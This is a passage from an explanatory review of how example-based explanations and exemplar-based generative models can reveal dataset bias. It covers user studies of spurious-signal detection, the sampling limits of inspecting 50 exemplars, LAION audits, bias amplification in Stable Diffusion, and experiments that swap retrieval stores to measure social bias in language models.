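A classifier can ignore a planted signal, so Adebayo and colleagues checked whether each classifier relied on it. They took images that had no signal and that the classifier did not assign to the chosen class, then added the signal. The classifier's spurious score is the share of these images that moved into that class. If 180 of 200 X-rays of older children switch to "pre-puberty" when a tag is added, the score is 0.9. They counted a classifier as defective if it scored above 0.85, and as sound if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals and every class.

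They then tested three kinds of explanation. Heat maps highlight the parts of an image that mattered to the decision. Concept scores measure how strongly a class depends on a feature the user names, such as the wrist. The third kind, which is closest to what an exemplar-based model offers, uses influence functions to rank the training images by their effect on a decision, so a person can look at the top ones.

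For an X-ray with a tag, the defective classifier's top-ranked training images included more tagged ones than the sound classifier's did. Someone who traced a tagged X-ray and noticed the tags in the results could have found the problem. But when the X-ray had no tag, a statistical test could not distinguish the two classifiers' rankings. The investigator therefore has to choose an image that contains the signal, which is hard to do deliberately without knowing what the signal is.

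The rankings could even be falsely reassuring. A common check is whether the top-ranked training images belong to the same class as the image being investigated. All the tagged training images came from one class, so the defective classifier did better on this check than the sound one.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants saw the output of a dog breed classifier and rated how likely they were to recommend it for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers randomly split them into two groups and told only one group about the possible spurious signals. The table shows the median ratings.

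| What participants saw | Not told: sound model | Not told: defective model | Told: sound model | Told: defective model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Top-ranked training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

None of the three kinds of explanation led the uninformed participants to reject the defective model. All three lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, but the training images also lowered the non-defective model's rating to 3. The training images seem to have made these participants more cautious about every model without helping them tell a bad one from a good one. Among the informed participants, only those who saw concept scores rejected the defective model.

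These medians are coarse. Informed participants who saw only predictions rated the defective model higher than the sound one, which is presumably noise. The blur was much harder to detect than the tag. On a scale where 1 means a heat map highlights exactly the planted signal, the heat maps for hand X-rays scored 0.65 to 0.81 for the tag and 0.13 to 0.21 for the blur.

### Peeky and Stretchy

Whether someone recommends a model is also an indirect measure of whether they have found a bias in it. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) report in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* that people in their pilot studies called a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. The researchers therefore asked participants directly which features a classifier relied on.

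They used Two4Two, a program that draws two abstract animals made of eight blocks. Peeky's legs point inwards and Stretchy's outwards. Because nobody has seen these animals before, no participant starts with more knowledge than another. Sixt and colleagues then added two biases:

- **Colour.** When the position of the legs was ambiguous, Stretchies were more likely to be red and Peekies blue. Colour therefore helped the classifier with its hardest cases. It was much more evenly mixed among the clear cases.
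- **Shape.** Among the clear cases, Peekies mostly had cubic blocks and Stretchies round ones. Shape gave no help with the ambiguous animals.

Changing one feature at a time showed how much the classifier used each. Changing the legs reversed 41.7% of its decisions, changing the colour 7.1% and changing the shape 3.9%. Changing the background reversed 2.6%, but in no consistent direction.

The simplest explanation they tested was a grid of 50 images in five columns, ranging from those the classifier scored as most likely to be Peekies to those it scored as most likely to be Stretchies. The second used counterfactuals, in which a network gradually redraws an animal so that the classifier's prediction changes. The third showed examples of concepts that a program had extracted from the classifier, with the relevant regions highlighted.

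Participants watched training videos, passed comprehension tests and then marked each of five features as relevant or irrelevant, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after Sixt and colleagues excluded people who misunderstood the task. This left 43 of 50 participants in the first study, which tested only the grid, and 192 of 240 in the main study.

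| Explanation | Legs | Colour | Shape | Background | Posture | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, first study | 86.0 | 48.8 | 74.4 | 86.0 | 72.1 | 73.4 |
| Grid, main study | 85.9 | 59.2 | 93.0 | 95.8 | 70.4 | 80.8 |
| Counterfactuals | 100.0 | 82.3 | 90.3 | 79.0 | 71.0 | 84.5 |
| Concepts | 45.8 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 18.6 | 32.2 | 32.2 |

Overall, the grid of plain examples scored far better than the concepts, and its score was not significantly different from that of the counterfactuals. This supports the idea that simply showing people examples is worthwhile, especially since the grid needs only images and the classifier's outputs.

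People with the grid did little better than chance at finding the colour bias in either study, even though the question mentioned colour as a possibility. In the main study, 93% of them found the shape bias, which was easier to see but affected the classifier less.

An earlier test of the same program had a similar outcome. Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt (2021), in *Two4Two*, gave 30 people a grid of 150 images and asked them to judge a list of hypotheses. The animals' colour and rotation were both biased. 43% of participants identified the colour bias and 47% identified the rotation bias.

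The written answers in the main study help explain why people missed biases. Many people expected every image to fit a hypothesis, so they ruled out colour after seeing a few blue Stretchies. Most of those who reasoned this way failed to find the colour bias. Others thought in terms of tendencies and coped better with exceptions. This matters for real datasets because their skews nearly always have exceptions. In LAION-5B, for example, male faces are associated with anger, but a person would still find plenty of smiling men.

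The opposite mistake is to generalize from too few examples. *ExSum* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) describes a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. In one review, the classifier gave great weight to the word "memorable", which might suggest that it gives any more positive word at least as much weight. This was true of only 3.1% of such words.

### Planted words in film reviews

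With text, a person also has to read each example and work out which part matters. In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) planted words in film reviews so that the words predicted whether a review was positive. In one version, they inserted one of six neutral adjectives into positive reviews only. They trained a classifier on the altered reviews and asked nine graduate students in machine learning and language processing to identify the planted words from ten reviews it had misclassified. The students could also type in their own text and see how the classifier responded.

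| What the students saw | Planted words found | Average number of texts tried | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential training reviews | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 minutes |
| The misclassified review with important words highlighted | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 minutes |
| Influential training reviews with important words highlighted | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 minutes |

With training examples alone, the students found almost nothing and mostly gave up early. Highlighting the important words made the same kind of examples the most useful explanation. Nine people is a small sample, but the gap between 3.7% and 47.0% is large, and the students were specialists who knew they were looking for individual words.

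The researchers had the same difficulty with real data. They examined a classifier of offensive tweets and saw nothing odd in the training tweets that had influenced its mistakes. A program then listed the words that contributed most to that influence, which included "white", "you" and the exclamation mark. Hiding the word "white" changed 33.3% of the classifier's decisions on tweets that contained it, compared with 1.8% for a random word.

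They did make one discovery by reading examples. A question-answering classifier had wrongly answered whether veterinary science is the same as veterinary medicine, and the most influential training example asked whether one kind of basil is the same as another. For other mistakes too, the examples shared the question's form but not its subject. The classifier did turn out to depend on this wording. Asking whether the two things were different should have reversed every answer, but it reversed only 23% of them. Examples can therefore suggest a problem nobody had in mind, at least to experts studying a model's mistakes. This problem was more a weakness of the classifier than a skew in the data, because the wording was not associated with any particular answer.

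Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, are more optimistic. They studied a classifier that decides whether one sentence follows from another. Such classifiers often answer yes just because the second sentence repeats words from the first. For one pair of sentences about a manager and a secretary, the training examples that most supported a "yes" included a sentence paired with an exact copy of itself and several other pairs with many words in common. When the researchers removed the most supportive 10% of the training data for each test pair and retrained, the classifier's confidence fell by 11.6% on average, whereas removing a random 10% made almost no difference.

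A reader who suspects the shortcut can easily see it in those pairs. But Han and colleagues already suspected it, and they took their test sentences from a collection that other researchers had built to expose it. They also developed a measure of how much a suspected shortcut affects a classifier's decisions. Adebayo and colleagues object that this approach starts from a known signal, and so do Pezeshkpour and colleagues. The study by Han and colleagues is good evidence that people can use influential examples to confirm a shortcut they already suspect, but it doesn't show that people can discover an unsuspected one this way.

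### Cases in which examples helped

Showing people examples has worked best on a different task, judging whether a classifier has labelled an image correctly. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, gave this task to 320 members of the public. Some saw only the image, the label and the classifier's confidence. Others also saw a heat map or the three most similar training images with the same label.

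On everyday objects and animals, people shown the three images were right 76.1% of the time. Those shown heat maps scored between 72.1% and 73.9%, and those shown neither scored 72.4%. In a small follow-up with machine learning researchers, six people shown similar images averaged 76.7%, and five shown heat maps averaged 68.0%.

The images helped because they gave people something to compare. If the classifier calls a bird a lorikeet and the three lorikeets from the training set have colours that this bird lacks, the label is probably wrong. But the comparison requires some knowledge of the subject. When identifying dog breeds, people shown the three images scored 57.2%, worse than the 61.7% scored by people given no explanation. This test included pictures that the researchers had subtly altered to fool the classifier. For these pictures, the similar images often showed a breed almost identical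 to the right one, and people tended to accept the wrong label.

Nguyen and colleagues didn't test whether people could find a bias. Their participants always had a specific question to answer, and the examples were chosen to be relevant to it. Someone who looks through a model's stored training examples without a question in mind has neither advantage.

Another reply to the negative findings is that the examples contain the information even if people can't see it. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replaced the human inspector with a second classifier. The planted signals were a small square, a stripe and random noise over the whole image. For each signal, they trained 100 defective and 100 sound models on simple computer-drawn shapes. They trained the second classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind, then tested whether it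 could tell if explanations from the remaining models came from a defective or a sound one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Images | Explanation | Square | Stripe | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes | Influential training images | 88.7% | 88.1% | 79.5% |
| Flat shapes | Heat maps | 79.9% | 83.1% | 71.7% |
| Solid shapes | Influential training images | 67.5% | 86.7% | 70.3% |
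| Solid shapes | Heat maps | 100% | 99.6% | 98.7% |

The inspector did better than chance even when the image under investigation contained no signal and belonged to an unaffected class. In these cases, where a person would have no evidence to judge from, it was right between 61.5% and 86.0% of the time with influential training images, depending on the signal and the type of shape. This contradicts Adebayo and colleagues' conclusion that explanations for ordinary images reveal nothing about an unknown signal.

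Cardozo and colleagues also criticize how the earlier study measured this. Its score for heat maps was almost the same for an ideal explanation (0.991) as for noise (0.996), so it could not have detected a good method. The criticism is weaker for training examples, where their own version of the score did separate an ideal explanation (0.500) from noise (0.915).

However, although the inspector was given no description of the signal, it had been trained on the explanations of 70 models with exactly that defect. An investigator with a single model and no idea what might be wrong with it has no such training set. Cardozo and colleagues also don't dispute the results of the user study. They agree that people often can't see the information and suggest developing tools to extract it.

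### Why it helps to have a suspicion

Most of these results fit the explanation that people can see a bias only by comparing the right groups of examples, because a bias is a difference between groups. Someone who suspects that hospital tags matter can sort the hand X-rays by whether they have a tag and find that all the tagged ones come from younger children. Someone without that suspicion looks at one X-ray after another and probably pays attention to the bones.

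There are also many possible comparisons. Thirty features of a photograph, such as the subject's sex, the lighting and the background, form 435 pairs that might be associated. In a dataset with no real associations, about 22 of those pairs would still pass the usual 5% test for statistical significance by chance. A person who has one pair in mind avoids both problems. Deciding whether an association is spurious then takes knowledge of the field, as Adebayo and colleagues point out, because a person can't tell from an X-ray alone that a tag is medically irrelevant.

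Someone browsing the store of an exemplar-based generator is in some ways worse off than the participants in these studies. Sixt and colleagues' participants saw a grid of 50 images in a helpful order and were asked about specific features, whereas a store may hold millions of images in no order. The log of draws narrows these down to the exemplars behind a particular output, but seeing those is similar to seeing influential training reviews with no words highlighted.

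One advantage of a generator over a classifier is that its outputs are themselves examples. A classifier that relies on a hospital tag in X-rays returns only a label, whereas a generator trained on the same X-rays would probably draw the tag. The public noticed racial bias mainly in how a system performed, so looking for a skew in the outputs may be the best way to start suspecting a bias. If nearly all the nurses that a model generates are women, an investigator knows to count the women and men among the nurses in the stored examples. None of these studies tested checking the outputs first and then the stored examples, and doing so would not help with a skew that is equally hard to see in both, such as a slight blur.

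Software could also supply the list of features. The language model in Aivalis and colleagues' method already lists the attributes of pictures, and a program could check every pair of attributes for an association. The investigator would then start from these candidates and use the stored images to judge which ones are real. The list would include only what the language model detects and describes, so it might miss faint traces of compression, as people do.

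## What stored examples can and cannot show about bias in a dataset

A dataset bias is a property of many examples together. A skew toward male surgeons, for example, lies in how many photographs show them compared with female surgeons, not in any single photograph. An explanation by exemplar links a single output to one image or a handful, so an investigator has to collect many explanations and count to find a bias this way.

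If a model picks its exemplars with equal probability, the exemplars behind a random batch of outputs are a random sample of the stored examples. An investigator who reads the log of draws then learns no more about the dataset than by opening the same number of files at random. The log is more useful when the investigator traces only the outputs with a certain feature, as in the example of the nurses.

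### What fifty exemplars reveal

One person can realistically examine 50 images. *Interactive Discovery and Exploration of Visual Bias in Generative Text-to-Image Models* (2025) describes a tool that generates 50 images per concept, a number chosen because earlier work had used it and it keeps the calculations fast. More images would make the measurements more reliable but slower.

Suppose 70% of the people in a store are men, and an investigator estimates this share from 50 random exemplars. The standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is

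√(0.7 × 0.3 / 50) ≈ 0.065

or 6.5 percentage points. About 95% of such samples would put the share of men between 57% and 83%. This is enough to show that men are the majority, but not to tell a store with 70% men from one with 60% or 80%.

Rare patterns are easy to miss. If a misleading association appears in 1% of the images, there is about a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) that none of the 50 exemplars contains it.

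| Random exemplars | Standard error for a 70% share | Chance of missing a 1% pattern entirely |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.5 points | 60% |
| 300 | 2.6 points | 5% |
| 1,000 | 1.4 points | 0.004% |

Even 300 exemplars would contain only about three cases of the pattern, which a person could easily take for oddities.

### Which biases the exemplars could reveal

A large imbalance is the easiest bias to find, because the investigator only has to count. Small groups are harder to assess. A group that makes up 2% of the store has a 36% chance of not appearing among 50 exemplars, and if one member does appear, the true share could just as well be 1% or 5%.

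Detecting a misleading association takes more exemplars, because only some of them bear on it. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues scored the association between male faces and anger in LAION-5B at 0.42. Their measure is how much more often two attributes occur together than chance would produce, divided by the largest possible excess. If 60% of the faces are men's, a score of 0.42 means that men make up 60% + 0.42 × 40%, or about 77%, of the angry faces. If one face in twenty is angry, fifty random exemplars would include two or three angry faces, far too few to distinguish 77% from 60%. A difference of this size would just reach statistical significance with about 33 angry faces, which would require about 660 exemplars.

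The log helps a great deal if an investigator already suspects the association. They can generate faces until 50 of them are angry, then look up the exemplars for those 50. If angry outputs usually come from angry exemplars, nearly all 50 lookups are relevant, and a 17-point difference would probably stand out. But the user studies suggest that people rarely find a pattern they don't already suspect.

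An investigator can see large differences in quality, such as one group's photographs being much darker, but can spot wrong labels only if the store keeps the labels and the investigator can judge them. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) reports using a simple web page for browsing examples to find defects in a set of labelled photographs of people. The labellers had probably used the subject's gender, clothes and make-up as clues, which makes the labels unreliable for measuring bias. Proxy labels, such as arrests recorded in place of crimes, are harder to catch because every one can be accurate.

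A group missing from the dataset has no exemplars to find. Its absence from a sample is weak evidence that it is missing from the whole store, since a group that makes up almost 6% of the store has a 5% chance of not appearing among 50 random exemplars. Counting the whole store would show which groups on the investigator's list are missing. The model might still generate a member of a missing group by altering an exemplar from another group. The log would then show a mismatch between the output and its exemplar, a clue that the data alone could not provide.

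### Splitting a skew between the store and the weights

Apart from providing that clue and letting us trace selected outputs, the stored examples have so far served only as a dataset. An exemplar-based model also lets us work out how much of a skew in the outputs comes from the stored examples and how much the weights add. The split below is derived from the general formula. It is not an experimental result, and Norouzi and colleagues don't make it in their paper.

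Adding up p(x) over all possible images of men gives the share of outputs that show a man:

P(man) = (1/N) Σₙ T(man | xₙ)

Here T(man | xₙ) is the probability that the model turns the exemplar xₙ into an image of a man. Now let s be the share of men in the store, a the average probability that a male exemplar produces a man, and b the average probability that a female exemplar produces a woman. The formula becomes

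P(man) = s × a + (1 − s) × (1 − b)

Suppose the store is 70% men, and the transition keeps the attribute for 95% of men and 80% of women. The calculation is:

- men generated from men: 0.70 × 0.95 = 66.5%
- men generated from women: 0.30 × 0.20 = 6.0%

The outputs are therefore 72.5% men, 22.5 points above an even split. If the transition always kept the attribute, the outputs would be 70% men, so the store accounts for 20 of those points and the weights for the other 2.5. This is a small case of bias amplification, in which the outputs are more skewed than the data.

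An investigator would measure the split by generating images, looking up each one's exemplar in the log, and labeling both the image and the exemplar. With 1,000 outputs, the estimate of 2.5 points would have a standard error of about 1 point. With 50 outputs, the standard error would be more than 4 points, making the estimate useless.

The contribution of the weights depends on the store. The table keeps the two rates at 95% and 80% and changes only the store.

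| Men in the store | Men in the outputs | Contribution of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57.5% | +7.5 points |
| 70% | 72.5% | +2.5 points |
| 80% | 80.0% | 0 |
| 90% | 87.5% | −2.5 points |

When 80% of the people in the store are men, 80% of those in the outputs are too, so the weights seem to add no bias, even though they turn women into men at four times the rate they turn men into women. These two rates describe the weights better than the difference between the share of men in the outputs and in the store. A weight-only model has no such rates, because its outputs don't start from a particular man or woman.

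The derivation assumes that the program draws every exemplar with the same probability. If a retrieval model draws some stored images more often than others, s has to be weighted by how often each image is drawn. The derivation also assumes reliable labels, and small labelling errors matter when the effect is small. Suppose the transition never changes anyone's gender, but the classifier that labels the images mistakes 2% of women for men in real photographs and 10% in generated ones. With 30% women in the store, this alone would add 2.4 points to the apparent contribution of the weights. *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (2023) reports that measured shares can be far from the true ones even when the classifier's overall accuracy is high, because the error depends on its accuracy for each group.

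Bias attributed to the weights can still come from the data. If the decoder turns women into men because it saw more men during training, the skew in the dataset contributes to both parts of the split.

Researchers can make a rougher comparison for language models that read retrieved documents by running the same model with and without the documents. Parihar and Cheng (2026), in *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*, tested more than 13 types of social bias and were surprised to find that adding retrieved text reduced bias. Having the model reason step by step made its answers more accurate but increased the bias. The documents seem to have counteracted a bias in the model's weights, and someone reading only the documents would not have discovered that bias.

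### Auditing the data without a generative model

The main objection to using an exemplar-based model to find dataset bias is that anyone with the stored examples can audit them directly, without a generator. They can also use software to count millions of images instead of the 50 a person would look at.

The smaller of the two samples that Dominguez-Catena and colleagues audited had 37,331 faces, which gives a margin of error of about half a percentage point, compared with about 14 points for 50 exemplars. This margin covers only random sampling error. The team downloaded 464,161 of the roughly one million images they tried, and if the unavailable images differ from the rest, the estimates could be off by more than the margin.

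In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) processed every image they had from LAION-400M, an earlier collection of 400 million captioned web images. A detection program found about 200 million people who were large enough in the picture to judge, and classifiers labelled their perceived gender and race or ethnicity. The classifiers labelled about 42% as men and 35% as women, with the rest unclear or mixed.

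In their audit, Girrbach and colleagues also compared the people in images whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words with the people in the whole collection. Men appeared in the crime-related images 57% more often than expected, and Black people 51% more often. People who looked Middle Eastern appeared about three times as often as expected, while White and East Asian people appeared 22% less often. Someone browsing random exemplars almost certainly couldn't measure this, because crime captions and Middle Eastern faces are both uncommon.

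The labels can be wrong even when every image is counted. Two people labelled 648 of the images by race or ethnicity, and their agreement was 0.654 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Their average agreement with the classifier was almost the same, 0.638. The uncertainty comes from the categories as well as the software, and it would also affect an investigator looking at exemplars.

Both audits start from a list of groups. Zeng and colleagues show how to find differences without such a list, by comparing datasets with each other. They repeated their test of whether a network can tell which of three collections an image came from, each time keeping only one kind of information from the images. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

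| What the network received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The original images | 82.0% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| A map of which kind of object each pixel belongs to | 69.8% |
| A one-sentence description | 63.8% |
| The average colour | 48.5% |

Object-recognition programs and a language model then described the differences. The YFCC collection has many outdoor scenes and groups of people, while DataComp has more products and digital graphics on plain backgrounds. Zeng and colleagues suggest that this is partly because DataComp's filtering favoured pictures similar to those in ImageNet, which tend to show a single object. This explanation is about how people built the dataset, which the stored images don't show.

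The accuracy on the original images probably overstates how much the contents differ. *What Are We Really Measuring?* reports that similar classifiers partly recognize the traces left by resizing images of different original sizes. The classifiers assigned 75 to 83% of meaningless 100-by-100-pixel textures to DataComp, where that size is common. Grouping the images by content, without the collections' names, matched the true collections only 46.95% of the time. But that is a strict test, since the most obvious groups in a set of photographs may be animals and buildings rather than collections. Resizing does not easily explain Zeng and colleagues' result with one-sentence descriptions, so some of the difference in content must be real.

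Comparing collections also can't reveal a skew they all share. If women are equally under-represented in all three, the network has no difference to detect. *GELDA* (2023) instead uses a language model to suggest which attributes matter for a given kind of picture, then labels the images automatically. It reports finding known and previously unknown biases in real datasets. The method deliberately gives up some accuracy for flexibility, so its findings are better treated as leads to check.

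In reply to these audits, defenders of exemplar-based models can point to the split between stored examples and weights, because an audit of the data doesn't show what a model does with it. They can also reply that the audits were possible only because the datasets were public, whereas a complete exemplar-based model comes with its stored examples. This second reply is weaker because it is an argument for releasing training data, which developers can do with any kind of model.

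### Bias amplification in models without a store

Investigators can also compare a weight-only model's outputs with its training data. Software can label and count the outputs. For example, *DiffusionWorldViewer* (De Simone, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2023) displays the gender, race and age of the people an image generator produces. Subtracting the share of men in the training data from their share in the outputs gives the same 2.5 points as in the worked example, without any log. The difficulty is choosing which training images to compare the outputs with.

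Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, show how much depends on this choice. They studied Stable Diffusion, a weight-only image generator that learned from LAION images. For each of 62 occupations they wrote four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and generated 500 images per prompt. They measured amplification as

|G − 50| − |T − 50|

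where G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T is the percentage in the training images. For engineers, T was 25 and G was 10, so the skew grew from 25 points to 40, an amplification of 15.

But more than half of the training captions stated the person's gender, while the prompts never did. Captions are more likely to mention gender when it is unusual for the job: 68% of the captions for female mechanics did so, compared with 30% for male mechanics. Training images whose captions don't mention gender are therefore more skewed than the whole set. Only 10% of the engineers in those images were women, the same share as in the outputs, so the amplification disappeared when the outputs were compared with those images alone.

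The table shows the average over all occupations and prompts for version 1.4 of the model.

| How they matched captions and prompts | Amplification |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Only captions that don't mention gender | 8.66 points |
| Only captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 points |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 points |
| The training captions themselves as prompts | 0.68 points |

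The last figure is partly a result of the method, because a prompt that says "female mechanic" nearly always produces a woman. For captions without gender words, the figure was 2.05 points. Even with both restrictions, results for the four prompts ranged from 1.11 to 8.72 points, so one prompt is not enough to tell whether a model amplifies bias. Seshadri and colleagues also left out occupations whose skew changed direction, and they labelled gender with CLIP, even though Stable Diffusion uses part of CLIP to process prompts.

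Logging which stored examples a model draws removes the need to choose a comparison set. This is a practical advantage of exemplar-based models, though it applies most clearly to those that generate without a prompt, such as the Exemplar VAE.

Weight-only models are also easier to study without prompts. In *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models on celebrity faces and on photographs of clothes. They labelled 10,000 generated images and a set of real images with the same classifier, so that its errors would partly cancel out. For clear-cut attributes of the faces, such as being male or wearing glasses, the shares of generated and real images with the attribute differed by 0.71 percentage points on average. The average difference was 3.25 points for attributes that are a matter of degree, such as smiling or looking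 young.

Some of that larger difference comes from the labels. Many faces are close to the line between smiling and not smiling, so a slight change in expression changes the label of many of them, while few faces are close to the line between wearing glasses and not. BigGAN, an older kind of generator, also shifted the shares more than the large diffusion model did, although its images were about as good by one standard measure. If these results carry over to exemplar-based models, the weights may add less than a percentage point to a skew in gender, and an investigator would need thousands of logged outputs to detect it.

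Girrbach and colleagues examined whether the data predict which concepts a model will associate with women or men. For thousands of words for jobs and social roles, they compared the share of women in LAION-400M with the share in Stable Diffusion's images. A straight-line fit explained about 64% of the variation between words, and results for CLIP were similar. That figure measures how well the data predict differences between words, not how much of the bias the data caused. If a model made every job 10 points more male than its data, a straight line would fit perfectly, even though those 10 points came from the model. In addition, the versions of Stable Diffusion they tested were trained on LAION-5B rather than LAION-400M.

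### The search for direct evidence

A brief search of the preprint server arXiv found no study that used an exemplar-based generator to discover a bias in a real dataset, although the search could easily have missed one. Such a study would be the most direct support for Norouzi and colleagues' suggestion. The nearest result is the generated ship whose sky came from photographs of planes, but that example illustrated source-tracing, and nobody went on to measure the association in the dataset.

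Other studies have used examples to expose biases in classifiers. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) describes a classifier that consults stored samples when it makes a decision. It was trained on handwritten digits whose background colour was strongly associated with the digit. In the cases shown, the stored samples with the most weight had the same background colour as the new image but showed a different digit, so anyone looking at them could see that the classifier was relying on colour. However, the researchers had planted the bias, made it very obvious and knew what to look for.

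In *xGEMs*, Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2018) generated new examples instead of storing old ones. They trained one classifier to recognize black and blond hair on a full set of faces, and another on a set in which everyone with black hair was male and everyone with blond hair was female. A generative model then altered each face until the classifier's prediction of hair color changed. For blond women, the altered face also changed gender in 5% of cases with the first classifier and 50% with the second. This clearly measures a planted bias, but the method needed a separate program to label gender, so they had to decide in advance to check for gender bias.

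*A Generic and Model-Agnostic Exemplar Synthetization Framework for Explainable AI* (2020) comes closer to an unplanned discovery. It generated typical examples of people a classifier would label high or low income. All the high-income examples were men born in the United States, while the low-income examples were people born in Mexico. Nobody had planted this pattern, but the examples show only what the classifier treats as typical, not how common such people are in its training data. They therefore can't establish whether the skew was in the data or how large it was. Counting the training records by sex, birthplace and income would answer both questions.

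## Changing the store to test for a bias or remove it

Someone who suspects that certain stored examples cause a skew can do more than look at them. Developers can extend, restrict or swap a store after training, as Blattmann and colleagues did when they exchanged photographs for paintings. An investigator can therefore change the suspected exemplars and see whether the outputs change too. For the generated nurses who are nearly all women, the test has four steps:

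1. The investigator generates 200 nurses, counts the women, and records each image's random seed, the number that fixes all of the program's random choices.
2. The investigator replaces some of the female nurses in the store with male nurses and leaves the weights alone.
3. The program generates 200 images from the same seeds, and the investigator compares each one with its earlier version.
4. As a control, the investigator restores the store, replaces the same female nurses with other female nurses, and compares again.

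Fixing the seeds makes small effects easier to detect. Suppose the first batch contains 180 women and the second 170. If the batches were unrelated, that gap could easily be chance. But suppose that, when images with the same seed are compared, 12 changed from women to men and only 2 from men to women. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1.3% of the time.

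Replacing exemplars works better than deleting them. In the Exemplar VAE, a seed might select exemplar number 4,812. If deletions shift the numbering, the same seed selects a different photograph, which also changes outputs that are unrelated to the edit. In a retrieval model, deleting an image makes the search return the next-closest one, which may also show a female nurse.

### What the result proves

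If we replace exemplars of female nurses with exemplars of male nurses and keep the weights and seeds the same, any change in the outputs must come from the replacement. Such a change shows that these exemplars influence this model's outputs. It doesn't show that women make up a larger share of nurses in the store than in real hospitals. Finding out what the model would have learned without the original images would take retraining. The new exemplars may also differ from the old ones in more than gender. If the male nurses are mostly older, the edit changes both age and gender.

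A single exemplar can visibly change an image generator's output. As a worst case, Lebensold, Sanjabi and colleagues (2024), in *DP-RDM*, gave Blattmann and colleagues' generator a store of blank images and one picture of the Eiffel Tower with a photo agency's watermark. The watermark was clearly visible in the generated pictures, even when the generator retrieved six images at a time. In an ordinary store, other pictures of the tower would dilute the effect.

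If replacing exemplars changes nothing, the weights may produce female nurses whatever the exemplar shows, similar exemplars may remain in the store, or the program may rarely have used the ones the investigator replaced. The log helps to distinguish these causes. If the program now starts from male nurses and still generates women, the weights are responsible. If it still retrieves women, the investigator has to replace more of those exemplars.

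### Swapping a language model's documents

Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025) ran a similar test on language models in *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*. They collected 64,142 sentences from datasets that pair stereotypes with their opposites, such as "women don't know how to drive" and "men don't know how to drive". They then asked 16 models questions for which the correct answer was "unknown", because the information given was not enough to answer them. In one, a man and a woman are late for a meeting, and the model has to say which of them was the secretary.

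For each question, a program retrieved ten sentences from the store. The models ran at a temperature of 0, a setting that removes most of the randomness and so does the job of a fixed seed. The bias score is

100 × (stereotyped answers − counter-stereotyped answers) / all questions

The table shows gender bias in two sizes of Qwen, a language model with published weights. A score of 0 means the model leans neither way.

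| Stereotyped sentences in the store | Qwen, 7 billion weights | Qwen, 14 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 10.02 | −2.38 |
| 100% | 24.01 | 4.61 |
| 75% | 20.73 | 2.63 |
| 50% | 15.43 | −3.08 |
| 25% | 11.50 | −5.26 |
| 0% | 10.17 | −8.43 |

The scores fall steadily as stereotypes are removed from the store, so the store clearly affects the answers. But with no stereotypes left in its store, the smaller model is still as biased as it was without retrieval. The remaining bias probably comes from its weights. With an evenly mixed store, it scores higher than without retrieval, although the confidence intervals overlap. This may be because retrieved sentences of any kind made the models less likely to answer "unknown", which gave the bias in the weights more chances to show.

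Changing the store lowered the smaller model's bias score more than the other remedies tested. With the fully stereotyped store, having another model summarize the sentences neutrally lowered the score from 24.01 to 18.30, and extra training on less biased answers lowered it to 21.68. The store had a much weaker effect when the question contained enough information to answer it.

Reading a store for signs of bias can miss some of its effects. The stereotyped sentences covered only gender, age, race and religion, yet they raised the smaller model's bias on questions about physical appearance from 10.79 to 23.54. An investigator looking for stereotypes about appearance might have found few or none in the store and concluded that it was harmless. Retrieval does not always add bias, however. Parihar and Cheng found that it reduced bias, which would fit these results if their documents leaned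 less towards stereotypes than their models did.

### Balanced stores with skewed results

A search of a balanced store can still return unbalanced results. Tikoo (2026), in *Towards FairRAG*, used a store of Wikipedia articles about 2,400 women and 2,400 men in 48 fields and asked GPT-4o mini to name role models and influential people in each field. An ordinary search gave women 12.5% of the exposure, a measure that gives more weight to documents near the top of the list. Women made up about 13% of the people the model cited.

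Adjusting the ranking towards equal exposure raised women's share of exposure to 52% and their share of citations to 63%. But the share of biographies the model cited correctly from the retrieved text fell from 86.5% to 61%. The study was small and tested only one language model and one search method. Also, an even split overall does not guarantee an even split within each field.

The search depends on its encoder, or embedding model. In *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025) measured this model's bias separately. They asked questions whose answer could be a man or a woman, such as who is a famous athlete known for breaking records. On their scale, −1 means that every result is about a man, and 1 means that every result is about a woman. The embedding model scored −0.25, and six language models working without documents scored between −0.51 and −0.67.

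They found that a straight line describes the combined system well:

output bias = s × retrieval bias + language model bias + error

Here s is the sensitivity, or how strongly the language model responds to the retrieved document. The general formula for exemplar-based models leads to the same kind of line. In the earlier example, 95% of male exemplars produced men and 80% of female exemplars produced women. On Kim and colleagues' scale, this gives

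output bias = 0.75 × store bias − 0.15

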